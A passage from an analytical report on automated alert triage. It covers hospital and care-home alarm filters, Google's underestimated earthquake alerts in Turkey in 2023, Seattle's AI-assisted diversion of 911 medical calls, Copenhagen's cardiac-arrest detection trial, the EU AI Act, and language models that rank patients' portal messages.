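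The researchers report that the average alert load fell by 72.5% from a baseline in which every nurse got every alert. Most of that drop could have come from sending alerts to fewer nurses, since sending each alert to just one of the four nurses would cut the average load by 75% without suppressing any.

The researchers also report a false negative rate of 2.3%, against 79% for the baseline. The study scored whether each alert went to the right nurse, so neither figure is a rate of missed falls. The baseline alerted everyone, so it could hardly have missed 79% of emergencies. The researchers took the correct answers from moments in the video when staff had called a nurse, which leaves out any danger the staff overlooked. The language model did seem to help with choosing a nurse, since accuracy was 98% with it and 78% with rules alone.

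One of the fixed rules is harder to defend. The system discards an alert if the nurse is too far away to arrive before the resident stands up. A nurse who arrives too late to prevent a fall can still help a resident lying on the floor, and would get there sooner if the system had sent the alert. The system does at least log the alerts it suppresses, so the home could find out afterwards what happened to those residents.

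### Evidence from patients

The VTaC and care-home systems were run on recordings of past events. Syed and Yasaei write that "nothing here is validated for bedside use". Some filters already process live alerts, but studies of them mostly measure the number of alerts.

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors, most with a history of unexplained fainting or similar episodes. After hospitals switched on an AI filter, the alerts clinicians had to review fell from 4,261 to 2,509. That is a drop of 1,752, but the filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, so about 745 of the drop had some other cause.

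Filters for patients at home can cut alerts much further, though mainly by ignoring changes too small or too brief to meet clinical criteria. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, removing faulty signals reduced the median number of alerts per patient from 74 a day to 67, and applying the clinical criteria reduced it to 5. Most of the suppressed alerts were therefore about real changes in the patient, so the filter's safety depends on whether doctors set those criteria correctly.

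*Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* measured something closer to what patients care about, death in hospital within 30 days. It compared deaths after alerts from ordinary monitors with deaths after alerts from a new algorithm. This comparison can show whether the algorithm's alerts pick out sicker patients, but because the study looked back at past cases, it cannot show whether silencing the other alerts would have prevented or caused deaths.

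No prospective trial appears to have tested whether software that silences hospital alarms changes patients' outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues called for research on how AI affects those outcomes. A hospital could begin by running a filter in the background while every alarm still sounded, and counting the real alarms it would have silenced. That would measure the harm without exposing patients to it. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to use the filter to silence alarms on some wards but not others, and follow enough patients to detect a difference in deaths, which are rare.

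## Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey, 2023

Google builds an earthquake warning system, Android Earthquake Alerts, into Android phones. It sends some warnings as loud alarms and others as ordinary notifications. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey. Before the first one, Google sent the loud alarm to only 469 phones, and most people in danger got no alert.

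### From shaking phones to an alert

An earthquake sends a fast, fairly harmless P-wave through the ground, followed by a slower, more damaging S-wave. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still can detect the P-wave with its accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the screen, and report it to Google's server with a rough location. The server checks the report against those from other phones, then estimates where the earthquake began and how large it is. An internet message travels faster than an S-wave, so people farther away can get a warning before the worst shaking reaches them.

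The server uses the earthquake's estimated size, or magnitude, to predict how far the shaking will spread and how strong it will be in each place. Seismologists measure that local strength, called intensity, on a separate scale from 1 to 12. In 2023 the system used the predicted intensity to choose between two alerts.

| | Be Aware | Take Action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted shaking | Light (intensity 3 or 4) | Stronger (intensity 5 or more) |
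| Screen | Ordinary notification | Fills the screen |
| Sound | Follows the phone's volume and Do Not Disturb settings | Loud alarm that overrides Do Not Disturb |

Google sends no alert for earthquakes below magnitude 4.5.

The phones send only movement data, with no urgency rating, so the server had no priority from a source to override. The 2023 failure is therefore evidence about automatic ranking and two-level alerts, not about relays that override a source's priority. A learned model did not cause the failure either. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, the system still relied on conventional signal-processing rules in 2025, when Google was adding AI forecasting.

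### What people received on 6 February

The first earthquake struck at 4.17 a.m. with a magnitude of 7.8. Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the real earthquake released more than 20,000 times the energy of a magnitude 4.9 earthquake.

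Google could have sent Take Action, its loud alarm, to about 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre, giving them up to 35 seconds' warning. It sent 469 of these alarms. It also sent a lower-priority notification, Be Aware, to about half a million people, many of whom were asleep. The notification said to expect light shaking, and anyone who saw it had no way to tell before the shaking began that Google had ranked it too low.

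Even a correct alert would have come too late for some people. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, simulated warnings for the same earthquake using recordings from conventional seismometers. People in Antakya, far from the epicentre, would have had about 35 seconds, but those in Gaziantep only about five. People take a median of nine seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on. Many victims were in buildings that collapsed, where taking cover might not have saved them. It is unknown how many lives a correct alert would have saved.

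The second earthquake, magnitude 7.5, struck about nine hours later. Google underestimated it too, sending 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. More people were awake to see the quieter Be Aware alerts, but these still warned only of light shaking.

### Why the estimate was so low

Google's researchers attributed the failure to three causes in a 2025 paper in *Science*, according to The Decoder's summary. The system analysed too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength. Too many phones gave unreliable readings, for example because someone had moved or dropped them. The weaker alerts, which failed to wake people, also made phones vibrate, which further confused the detection algorithm and interfered with the evidence the system needed to send the loud alerts.

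Other warning systems also have trouble estimating the size of very large earthquakes from their first seconds. Marcou and colleagues tested EPIC, an algorithm used by the US West Coast's public warning system, on this earthquake. EPIC uses at most four seconds of P-wave data from each seismometer, and its estimate peaked at magnitude 6.7. The earthquake began with a slow rupture of about magnitude 6.8 on a smaller fault, then spread to the main one. The whole rupture lasted close to 80 seconds, so a system that waited for it to finish would have warned most people in danger too late.

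This difficulty explains only part of Google's error, since 6.7 is still far above 4.9. A much smaller phone network, the Earthquake Network app, also did better, with about 33,000 users in Turkey at the time (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024, *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*). Using reports from only 20 phones, it sent alerts less than 13 seconds after the earthquake began and warned 382 users to expect strong shaking. But it ranked the danger in Antakya too low. Users there got about a minute's notice of moderate shaking, and the city experienced intensity 11. The app then missed the second earthquake because a rush of new users had overloaded its servers.

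Google's researchers revised their algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake. The BBC reports that the revised version generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This suggests that the phones had collected enough information to reveal the danger. It is weaker evidence of how the system will handle the next great earthquake, because the researchers already knew the right answer for this one.

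### How much harm the two levels did

If Google had sent the loud alarm to everyone it alerted before the first earthquake, about half a million more people would have got an alarm that could wake them. That is at most 5% of the 10 million who should have had one. The rest would still have got nothing, because the low estimate made the affected area look small. So most of the harm came from the estimate, not from dividing the alerts into levels. The division affected many more people in the second earthquake, when it kept the loud alarm from almost four million.

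A warning system can allow for low estimates by lowering its alert threshold. Marcou and colleagues tried three thresholds in their simulation of the first earthquake. EPIC's magnitude estimates were too low, and were the same in all three cases. When the system alerted only people for whom it predicted an intensity of at least 5, it missed 52% of those who later experienced intensity 7, and everyone in Antakya. With a threshold of 3 or 4, it alerted almost everyone who experienced intensity 7 or more.

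Weighing the harm of each possible error also favours a low threshold for the loud alarm. Most people would rather be woken by a harmless earthquake than sleep through a deadly one, but a system that matches the alert level to its best guess will withhold the alarm whenever the chance of strong shaking is below 50%.

Google replies that overestimates also do harm. Stogaitis warns that they risk "false alarms that erode public trust". Phone owners can turn earthquake alerts off, and anyone who did so after too many needless alarms would also miss the real one. Hospitals face the same danger from alarm fatigue, but one bad earthquake estimate can disturb millions of people at once.

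The evidence suggests that people tolerate unneeded alerts fairly well. More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to Google's alerts, and 79% of those who had felt no shaking still called the alert very helpful. In 2019, people in Los Angeles complained that they had not been alerted to light shaking from a distant earthquake, and the alert system's operators lowered the threshold. But the survey's respondents chose to take part, and most of those who felt nothing had probably received the quiet alert and might have been less positive about a siren at four in the morning.

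Quiet alerts may also reduce trust. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used a language model to analyse 511 social media posts about Google's alerts for a Turkish earthquake in April 2025. They report that users tended to find silent alerts unhelpful, and that some took them for a system failure. However, the researchers checked seven posts that the model had classed as describing silent alerts and found that only one writer had received one. Many of the others seemed to have received no alert, so the finding may reflect missing alerts more than quiet ones.

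### How the failure became public

In 2023 a team from the BBC programme *Newsnight* spoke to hundreds of people in Adana, Iskenderun and Osmaniye and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake, according to IntelliNews. Google told the BBC that it had sent alerts to millions of people before that earthquake. Micah Berman, who led the product, said the company was confident that "this system fired and sent alerts".

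Google gave the BBC thin evidence, a list of 13 social media posts. Only one mentioned a warning for the first earthquake, and the person who wrote it was not sure they had received one. Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023) also quotes a Google statement suggesting that people might not notice an alert in the middle of the night. That was a fair description of Be Aware alerts, but Take Action alerts are designed to wake people up.

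That September, *Do earthquake warning apps really work?* (Andrews, 2023) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the system had "detected and sent alerts for both major earthquakes". This was true, but it left out how few people had received the loud alarm. Outside researchers were still uninformed the following year, when Finazzi and colleagues described the Earthquake Network as apparently the only public warning system operating during the first earthquake.

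The full figures came out in July 2025, more than two years after the disaster, when Google acknowledged the failure to the BBC. Its researchers had by then described the failure in *Science*. Google had earlier claimed that alerts went to millions of people before the first earthquake, but the real number was about half a million. Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was "really frustrated that it took so long". Google's post about the *Science* paper gave three earthquakes as examples of how well the system works, and the 2023 disaster was not one of them. If Google had published the number of alerts at each level soon after the earthquake, outsiders could have seen the problem at once.

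### Performance since 2023

Stogaitis reports that the median error in the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. This is an improvement, but the median is a poor guide to the error in the rare, very large earthquakes that matter most, which was about 3 in February 2023.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul in April 2025. Google's system alerted more than 16 million people, with 90% true positives and 99% precision, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026). If those terms have their usual definitions, the system missed about 1.8 million people it should have alerted and sent about 160,000 alerts to people who did not need one. Neither percentage measures how many people got the right level of alert. The earthquake was also an easier test than those of 2023, because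 it was much smaller and struck in the middle of the day.

The system faced a harder test in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck. More than 11.4 million users got an alert between a few seconds and two minutes before the most destructive waves arrived, according to TechNews' *Android 地震警報系統又立功，委內瑞拉千萬人提前收到警告* (2026). That total does not show whether the people in most danger got the loud alarm. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots showing an estimated magnitude of 6.2. This was at least one unit too low, though early estimates can rise as more data arrive. It was still much closer than the estimate in 2023, and the system reached far more people.

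The system has also raised false alarms. In Brazil, it woke millions of people at 2 a.m. with an alert for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that had not happened, and Google shut the system down to investigate, according to the technology site PupuWeb.

Google has since added a third level, Be Ready, between the other two. Kerns (2026) reports in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* that Be Ready alerts will soon show a bright yellow notification with a map on the lock screen. This should help people when the predicted shaking falls just short of the top level. It would have helped little in February 2023, when the estimate was too low for most people to get any alert.

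Google describes its system as a supplement to national warning systems, not a replacement for them, but Turkey had no national public system in 2023. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments will rely on Google instead of building their own systems. In October 2026, Google expanded the service from 98 countries and regions to more than 200.

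## AI advice on emergency calls in Seattle

Google's server ranked earthquakes without human review. On medical calls to 911 in Seattle, AI software only advises, and a Fire Department dispatcher decides what happens next. However, the software's advice during calls has only ever favored a slower response.

### How the prompts work

Software from Corti, a Danish company, listens to every 911 medical call in Seattle. When a caller seems to have a minor problem, it displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the call to a nurse line. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Harold Scoggins, the fire chief, said the software relies on the caller's words, pace and tone.

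The nurses work in a call centre outside Dallas, Texas. They can give advice, arrange an online appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, order an ambulance or return the call to the dispatcher. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's private ambulance contractor, runs the line.

Here the caller is the source, the dispatcher is the relay and the ambulance service is the recipient. Transferring a call to the nurse line downgrades it, because an ambulance will come later, or not at all. Corti's software also reassesses the call's priority, but the dispatcher decides whether to act on that reassessment.

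The Fire Department began using the prompts in December 2023 without telling callers or the public. The public learned of them in June 2026 from *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), part of a Seattle Times investigation that is still the main public account of the system.

The department received 44% more low-level medical calls, such as those for sore throats and stomach aches, in 2021 than in 2017. An ambulance taking someone with a sore throat to hospital cannot respond to a heart attack. "We only have so many units to go out the door," Scoggins told the city council.

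### What the department has measured

In a 2024 press release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%.

Even the corrected figure is little evidence of safety, because it counts downgrades without showing how many were right. Software that picked callers at random would also increase transfers. The nurse line took about 8,000 of Seattle's callers in 2025. If the prompts caused the whole 32% rise and it lasted, about 1,900 of those callers would previously have stayed with the ordinary 911 system, and nobody has reported what happened to them.

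The department also wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, because some transferred far more callers than others. Sayre said in 2025 that this had not happened, so a caller's chance of getting an ambulance immediately still depends partly on which dispatcher answers.

In 2024, the nurses sent 59% of diverted callers to hospital by ambulance and another 14% by ride-share, according to AMR's own figures, which Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny*. The nurse line therefore delayed the ambulance for most callers rather than replacing it. Many of them could no doubt wait safely, since not everyone who needs to go to hospital has an emergency.

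AMR also reports that nurses rarely send a call back to the dispatchers because it is too urgent for a nurse to handle. That could mean dispatchers divert few urgent callers, or that the nurses fail to recognise the ones they get. To tell which, the city would have to follow diverted callers to hospital and record how sick they were and how long they had waited. In May 2026 the department said it had no measures to share on whether the AI improved callers' outcomes.

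### What callers and the public were told

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies likely to raise concerns about social justice. The Fire Department's ordinary dispatch software has been reviewed, and *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022), from the city auditor's office, reports on its use. The AI that advises dispatchers on whom to divert has not been assessed under the ordinance.

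The department has been more careful with a less risky Corti product. In August 2026 it began testing an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients so that crews can check their notes. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says that crews will tell patients about the app and turn it off if a patient objects. 911 callers are not told about Corti's other product and cannot opt out of it, although their ambulance may depend on it.

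In 2019 one of the city's technology officers warned the Fire Department that using AI on medical calls could be unfair to some callers, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo said bias could be linked to accents, disabilities and race. Accents are an obvious worry for software that works from speech, but the department has published nothing that shows whether callers with strong accents get more prompts.

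The department's main defence is that people remain in control. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" on every call and that nobody penalises dispatchers who ignore a prompt. Corti says it supports dispatchers' judgement and does not override it. Lombard also called the department's approach conservative and promised that from now on it would be open about its use of AI.

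That defence has some merit, because a dispatcher hears the caller directly and can notice a slurred word or laboured breathing that the software missed. Its strength depends on how often dispatchers reject a bad prompt, which the department has not reported. A busy dispatcher may also be inclined to accept a prompt to transfer a caller, because the transfer frees them for the next call.

### Pamela Hogan's calls, 2022

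Pamela Hogan called 911 on 8 April 2022, and a human dispatcher sent her to the nurse line, which had opened that February. Accounts of Seattle's AI often mention her case, but the AI prompts did not contribute to it because they began about 20 months later. Her case still shows what a downgrade could lead to in Seattle.

Hogan was 71 and lived alone on the seventh floor of a building for older people. At 4.18 p.m. she told the dispatcher that she had severe knee pain and couldn't get up. She then told the nurse that she had been stuck in bed all day and that her pain was 10 out of 10. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. AMR's dispatcher estimated three to four hours, but by then Hogan had left the call, and nobody told her.

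She called 911 four more times that evening. On the fourth call, at 5.25 p.m., she said that she had congestive heart failure and asked whether that would move her up. The dispatcher replied, "We're not going to play that game." She never spoke to a nurse again. AMR left her a voicemail at 2.29 a.m. saying that an ambulance was on its way. By then, AMR had reached three dozen other patients who had called after her and had not gone through the nurse line. The crew left three minutes after arriving at her building and recorded "patient not found", although Hogan had earlier said that they could break down her door.

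Six weeks later someone found her body beside her bed. Whether the wait killed her is unclear. Without an autopsy, the medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease and the date as 9 April, but her phone records show calls to a clinic and to bank customer service on 10 April.

Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR in 2025. Its medical experts argued that lying immobile had probably worsened her heart problems, while the defendants' experts said the Fire Department and the nurse line had responded properly to a complaint of knee pain. The judge refused to dismiss the case and later found that the city owed her a duty of care. A jury was due to hear the case in September 2026, but that summer the estate dropped the city from it and, within hours, settled with AMR on confidential terms, according to Beekman, in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour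 ambulance wait*. No court decided whether the delay caused her death.

The first decision to downgrade her call is easier to defend than the handling of her later calls. Knee pain is rarely an emergency, and a careful dispatcher could have sent her to a nurse. But each time she called back she gave new evidence, including the heart condition, and the dispatchers treated her priority as settled. Sue Pivetta, who has long trained 911 dispatchers, told Beekman that a nurse should have checked on her again.

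### Why the harm depends on what follows

Before 2022, AMR's ambulances had to reach less urgent patients within an hour at least 90% of the time, and the company paid penalties when too many were late. In 2021 the penalties totaled almost $1.4 million. When the nurse line opened, the city exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from the time limits and stopped tracking how long they took. Because of the exemption, Hogan's wait of more than ten hours did not violate the contract. In 2025 the exemption covered more than 4,600 ambulance rides.

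The exemption gave AMR a financial reason to prefer the nurse line, because AMR paid penalties for late ambulances only when the patient had not spoken to a nurse. The company says it now pays no late penalties in Seattle, and credits both the nurse line and better recruiting. City dispatchers, not AMR, choose which callers to transfer to the nurse line. But AMR gained from each downgrade and also ran the service that was supposed to catch mistaken ones.

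Such safeguards greatly affect when it is justified to divert a caller. If missing an emergency is 500 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance, diverting a caller is justified only when the chance of an emergency is below 0.2%. If a nurse rings back every half hour and catches nine in ten of the mistakes before they do harm, a wrong diversion is on average only 50 times as bad, and the limit rises to about 2%. Whether a prompt is reasonable or reckless can therefore depend on whether the city checks on waiting callers, even when the call is the same.

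Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that some other cities kept time limits for ambulances that nurses order and designed their systems to raise a patient's priority automatically when the ambulance is late. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, said she hadn't known that the city would stop tracking waits and would have objected if she had. Tim Burgess, then a deputy mayor, hadn't known either and now calls the change a mistake.

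The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Bob Kettle, its chair, wants the city to track these waits and consider restoring time limits. AMR would have to agree to any limits, because the five-year contract it signed in 2025 keeps the exemption. Councilmember Rob Saka's main concern was the AI, and he said "humans must be in the loop", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). People were involved throughout Hogan's case, and a limit on her wait would probably have helped her more than requiring human involvement.

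Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program but did not immediately give details. The evaluation will be more convincing if the evaluators had no part in setting up the system, since Sayre has worked in the university's department of emergency medicine. In November, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete, FireRescue1 reports.

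### Alerts that only raise priority: Copenhagen

In Copenhagen, ambulance dispatchers used Corti's technology for the opposite purpose, to spot calls that were more urgent than they seemed. A patient in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes, and a dispatcher can talk the caller through them only after recognising the arrest. During the first call, dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

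The software transcribed the call and passed the text to a classifier, a model that estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest. The classifier updated its estimate every second, and an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen if the estimate crossed a set threshold. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave dispatchers no reasons for its estimate.

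Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues first tested the model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls and published the results in 2019. It detected 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, more than the dispatchers did, and correctly classified 97.3% of the other calls, slightly fewer than the dispatchers did.

The same team then ran a randomised trial on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). The software randomly showed or hid its alert on each of 5,242 calls. The researchers then removed false alerts, repeat calls and cases where someone had already begun compressions, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

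| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the trial found no clear evidence that the alerts helped. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because the results are compatible with a recognition rate anywhere from about two percentage points lower to about seven points higher.

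The trial was also less likely to find a benefit than its designers expected. They had planned for a ten-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. This rate was high because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, which were probably the clearer ones. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%.

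The software could have helped more if dispatchers had followed it. On average, it flagged a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before they recognised one. Acting on every alert, shown or hidden, would have identified 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest. Many people would think this worthwhile, but in a city already short of ambulances it would make other patients wait.

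Dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because cardiac arrests were rare among the calls and so only 17.8% of the alerts were for confirmed ones. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers better, and they also called for fewer false alerts.

The Copenhagen and Seattle systems both leave the decision to a dispatcher, but their mistakes have very different results.

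| | Copenhagen: possible cardiac arrest | Seattle: send to the nurse line |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher follows a correct prompt | Help starts sooner | An ambulance stays free for someone else |
| Dispatcher follows a wrong prompt | An ambulance may go out needlessly | A patient who needs an ambulance waits, with no time limit |
| Dispatcher ignores a correct prompt | The arrest may go unrecognised, as it might have without the software | An ambulance may go out needlessly |
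| Dispatcher ignores a wrong prompt | Little changes | Little changes |

A system that only raises priority can still do harm, because dispatchers who come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance may miss some of the 15% of arrests that the software doesn't detect. But its wrong prompts mostly waste ambulance time, while those from Seattle's system can keep a patient from getting timely care.

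The trial therefore gives little support to what Seattle does now. Sayre co-authored it, and Corti was first used on Seattle's calls to test whether it could detect cardiac arrest there too. Recognising a cardiac arrest is a different task from judging that a caller has nothing seriously wrong. Sayre nevertheless told a 2025 symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. The city could test that claim by running a randomised trial like Copenhagen's, with the nurse-line prompts shown on some calls and hidden on others, and recording waits and outcomes.

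### Emergency calls under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the Act, a city could not claim lighter rules because a dispatcher has the final say. Software that ranks patients' written messages to a clinic would fall under this point only if it served one of those purposes.

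The wording does not distinguish between raising and lowering priority. Copenhagen's alerts and Seattle's prompts would both appear to qualify if a European ambulance service used them, although only Seattle's prompts are designed to slow a response.

High-risk systems remain legal, but their developers must meet requirements on data and documentation, as Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, notes in a submission on the Act. Before a system goes on the market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must follow the rules on correct use, keep it under human oversight and monitor how it works. In certain cases they must also inform the people it affects, according to a submission by Access Now, another digital rights group.

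A developer can claim an exemption from the high-risk category for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that adding a human decision-maker is not enough to qualify, and they treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Seattle's prompts would be hard to exempt on this reading, since their purpose is to influence the dispatcher's decision during the call. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

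The obligations for systems on this list apply from 2 December 2027. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the EU postponed some of them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also exempts systems already in use before the December 2027 date unless their design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that installs call-ranking software in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

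## AI ranking of patients' messages to clinics

Many American patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a website linked to their medical records, but a clinic may not open a message for days. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians received 229 messages a week, and notes that clinicians tend to read messages in the order the inbox shows them. If the inbox sorts by arrival, a patient with new chest pain waits behind everyone who wrote earlier about a form or a repeat prescription.

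When patients do not mark how urgent their messages are, an intermediary that does not judge urgency itself can only order them by time of arrival. Software that reads the messages could order them better if its judgement is good enough or its mistakes do little harm.

### How Duke's endocrinology clinic sorts its inbox

Duke Endocrinology, in North Carolina, gets hundreds of portal messages a week. Many are administrative, but they used to go straight to doctors and other senior clinicians. The division then set up a team of nurses to intercept every message, answer what they could and forward the rest. This moved the work to the nurses, who had to read each message to find out where it belonged, and backlogs built up.

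By February 2026 a language model was labelling each message by category of request as it arrived, according to DIHI, the Duke innovation institute that built the system. Nurses can see the labels before opening a message, so they can sort the inbox by category, deal with similar requests together and find time-sensitive problems sooner.

The categories describe a message's purpose, which is only a rough guide to its urgency. If a patient asks for an appointment and mentions fainting in the last line, the model might file the message under scheduling. For now, a nurse opens it and can notice the fainting. DIHI is working with Epic, the company whose software runs the inbox, to route scheduling requests, insurance approvals and forms automatically. The message about fainting could then go to a scheduler with no medical training.

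DIHI, which built the system, reports that the nurses' average turnaround has fallen from about three days to one, but a formal evaluation was only starting in February 2026. Reordering messages does not by itself change the average wait, so if the figure is right, the nurses must be getting through messages faster, or something else must have changed, such as the number of staff.

### Comparing messages two at a time

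Gatto and colleagues built PMR-Bench, a test for software that ranks messages by urgency. Clinicians disagree about what counts as urgent, and a label such as "urgent" doesn't rank the messages that share it. The researchers therefore had models compare two messages at a time and choose which one staff should read first.

The test contains 1,569 messages. Of these, 1,121 come from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, and 388 are real portal messages from an American hospital. Experts wrote the other 60 in the style of portal messages. The real and imitation portal messages come with details from a patient's record, such as diagnoses and medications.

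For the Reddit and hospital messages, the researchers had a language model place each message on a six-level scale based on the clinician's reply. A reply that sent the patient to an emergency department put the message at level 1, and advice on self-care put it at level 5. This made a large test practical, but if a clinician underestimated a patient's problem, the answer key contains the same mistake. For the 60 imitation messages, nurses and doctors compared the pairs themselves.

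To rank an inbox, the software has a model compare every pair of messages twice, once in each order, because the order can affect the answer. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs and so needs 870 comparisons. The software adds up each message's wins, giving more weight to clear wins, and sorts the inbox by the totals. The comparisons take a lot of computing, but they can run while the clinician is away or seeing patients.

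The researchers trained several models for the task. A version of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, was the most accurate on the hospital's messages. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

| Difference in urgency | Pairs tested | MedGemma before training | MedGemma after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five levels | 51 | 80% | 92% |
| Two or three levels | 274 | 74% | 78% |
| One level | 241 | 60% | 72% |
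| All pairs | 566 | 68% | 77% |

Even after training, the model got about four of the 51 easiest pairs wrong, where one patient needed far more urgent care than the other. In an inbox of 30, the model compares each message with 29 others, so a single wrong comparison would rarely move a message far. But the errors may not be independent. If a patient plays down serious symptoms, their message could lose most of its comparisons for that reason.

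The researchers also scored how models ranked whole inboxes, with lower scores for putting urgent messages at the bottom. On the hospital's messages, training raised one small model's score from 0.52 to 0.77. The score is useful for comparing models, but a clinic cannot use it to work out how many emergencies would end up in the bottom half of its inbox. Both scores come from one inbox of about 30 messages, which the researchers chose to cover a range of urgency.

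### Calling in a person when two models disagree

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, asked models to choose a response to each message instead of ranking the messages. The choices were self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. They tested six language models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, on 300 messages from a medical advice website. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included a few worked examples, in this case up to 12.

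Two researchers chose the final labels by reviewing another language model's labels, and they changed 38% of them. No clinician made the final decisions, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3%, or 16 of the 300 messages. The rate is low partly because 144 of the messages needed only self-care and could not be under-triaged. The 16 included 10 of the test's 26 emergencies. The model assigned those 10 to review within 24 to 48 hours. In a sorted inbox, they would still be near the top, and a nurse might read them within minutes. If the software instead told the patients to wait a day or two, the error could be fatal.

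Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one more emergency than GPT-4o-mini, but it chose a routine appointment or self-care for eight of the 63 messages that needed urgent or emergency care, while GPT-4o-mini did so for only one. A clinic that compared only the number of emergencies recognised would pick the model that left more seriously ill patients among the routine cases.

Zhou and Li then tested a form of deferral that uses two models. If both give the same answer, the software accepts it, and if they differ, a person decides. Across five pairs of models, between 32% and 43% of messages went to a person. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had the most accurate shared answers. Out of every 100 messages, this pair would send 36 to a person and give the same answer on 64, and about 26 of those 64 answers would be wrong.

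Agreement between two models is more reliable for some priority levels than for others. When both models chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. They were right much more often when both chose self-care. Zhou and Li suggest that software might accept shared self-care ratings, with regular audits, while a person checks every message that needs urgent review or may be an emergency.

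That would save staff a lot of work, but nobody would read the messages the software accepts. None of the four best models chose self-care or a routine appointment for an emergency, but the test included only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as one in nine. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, and unlike the certified alarm filter, this rule has no guaranteed error limit.

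### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

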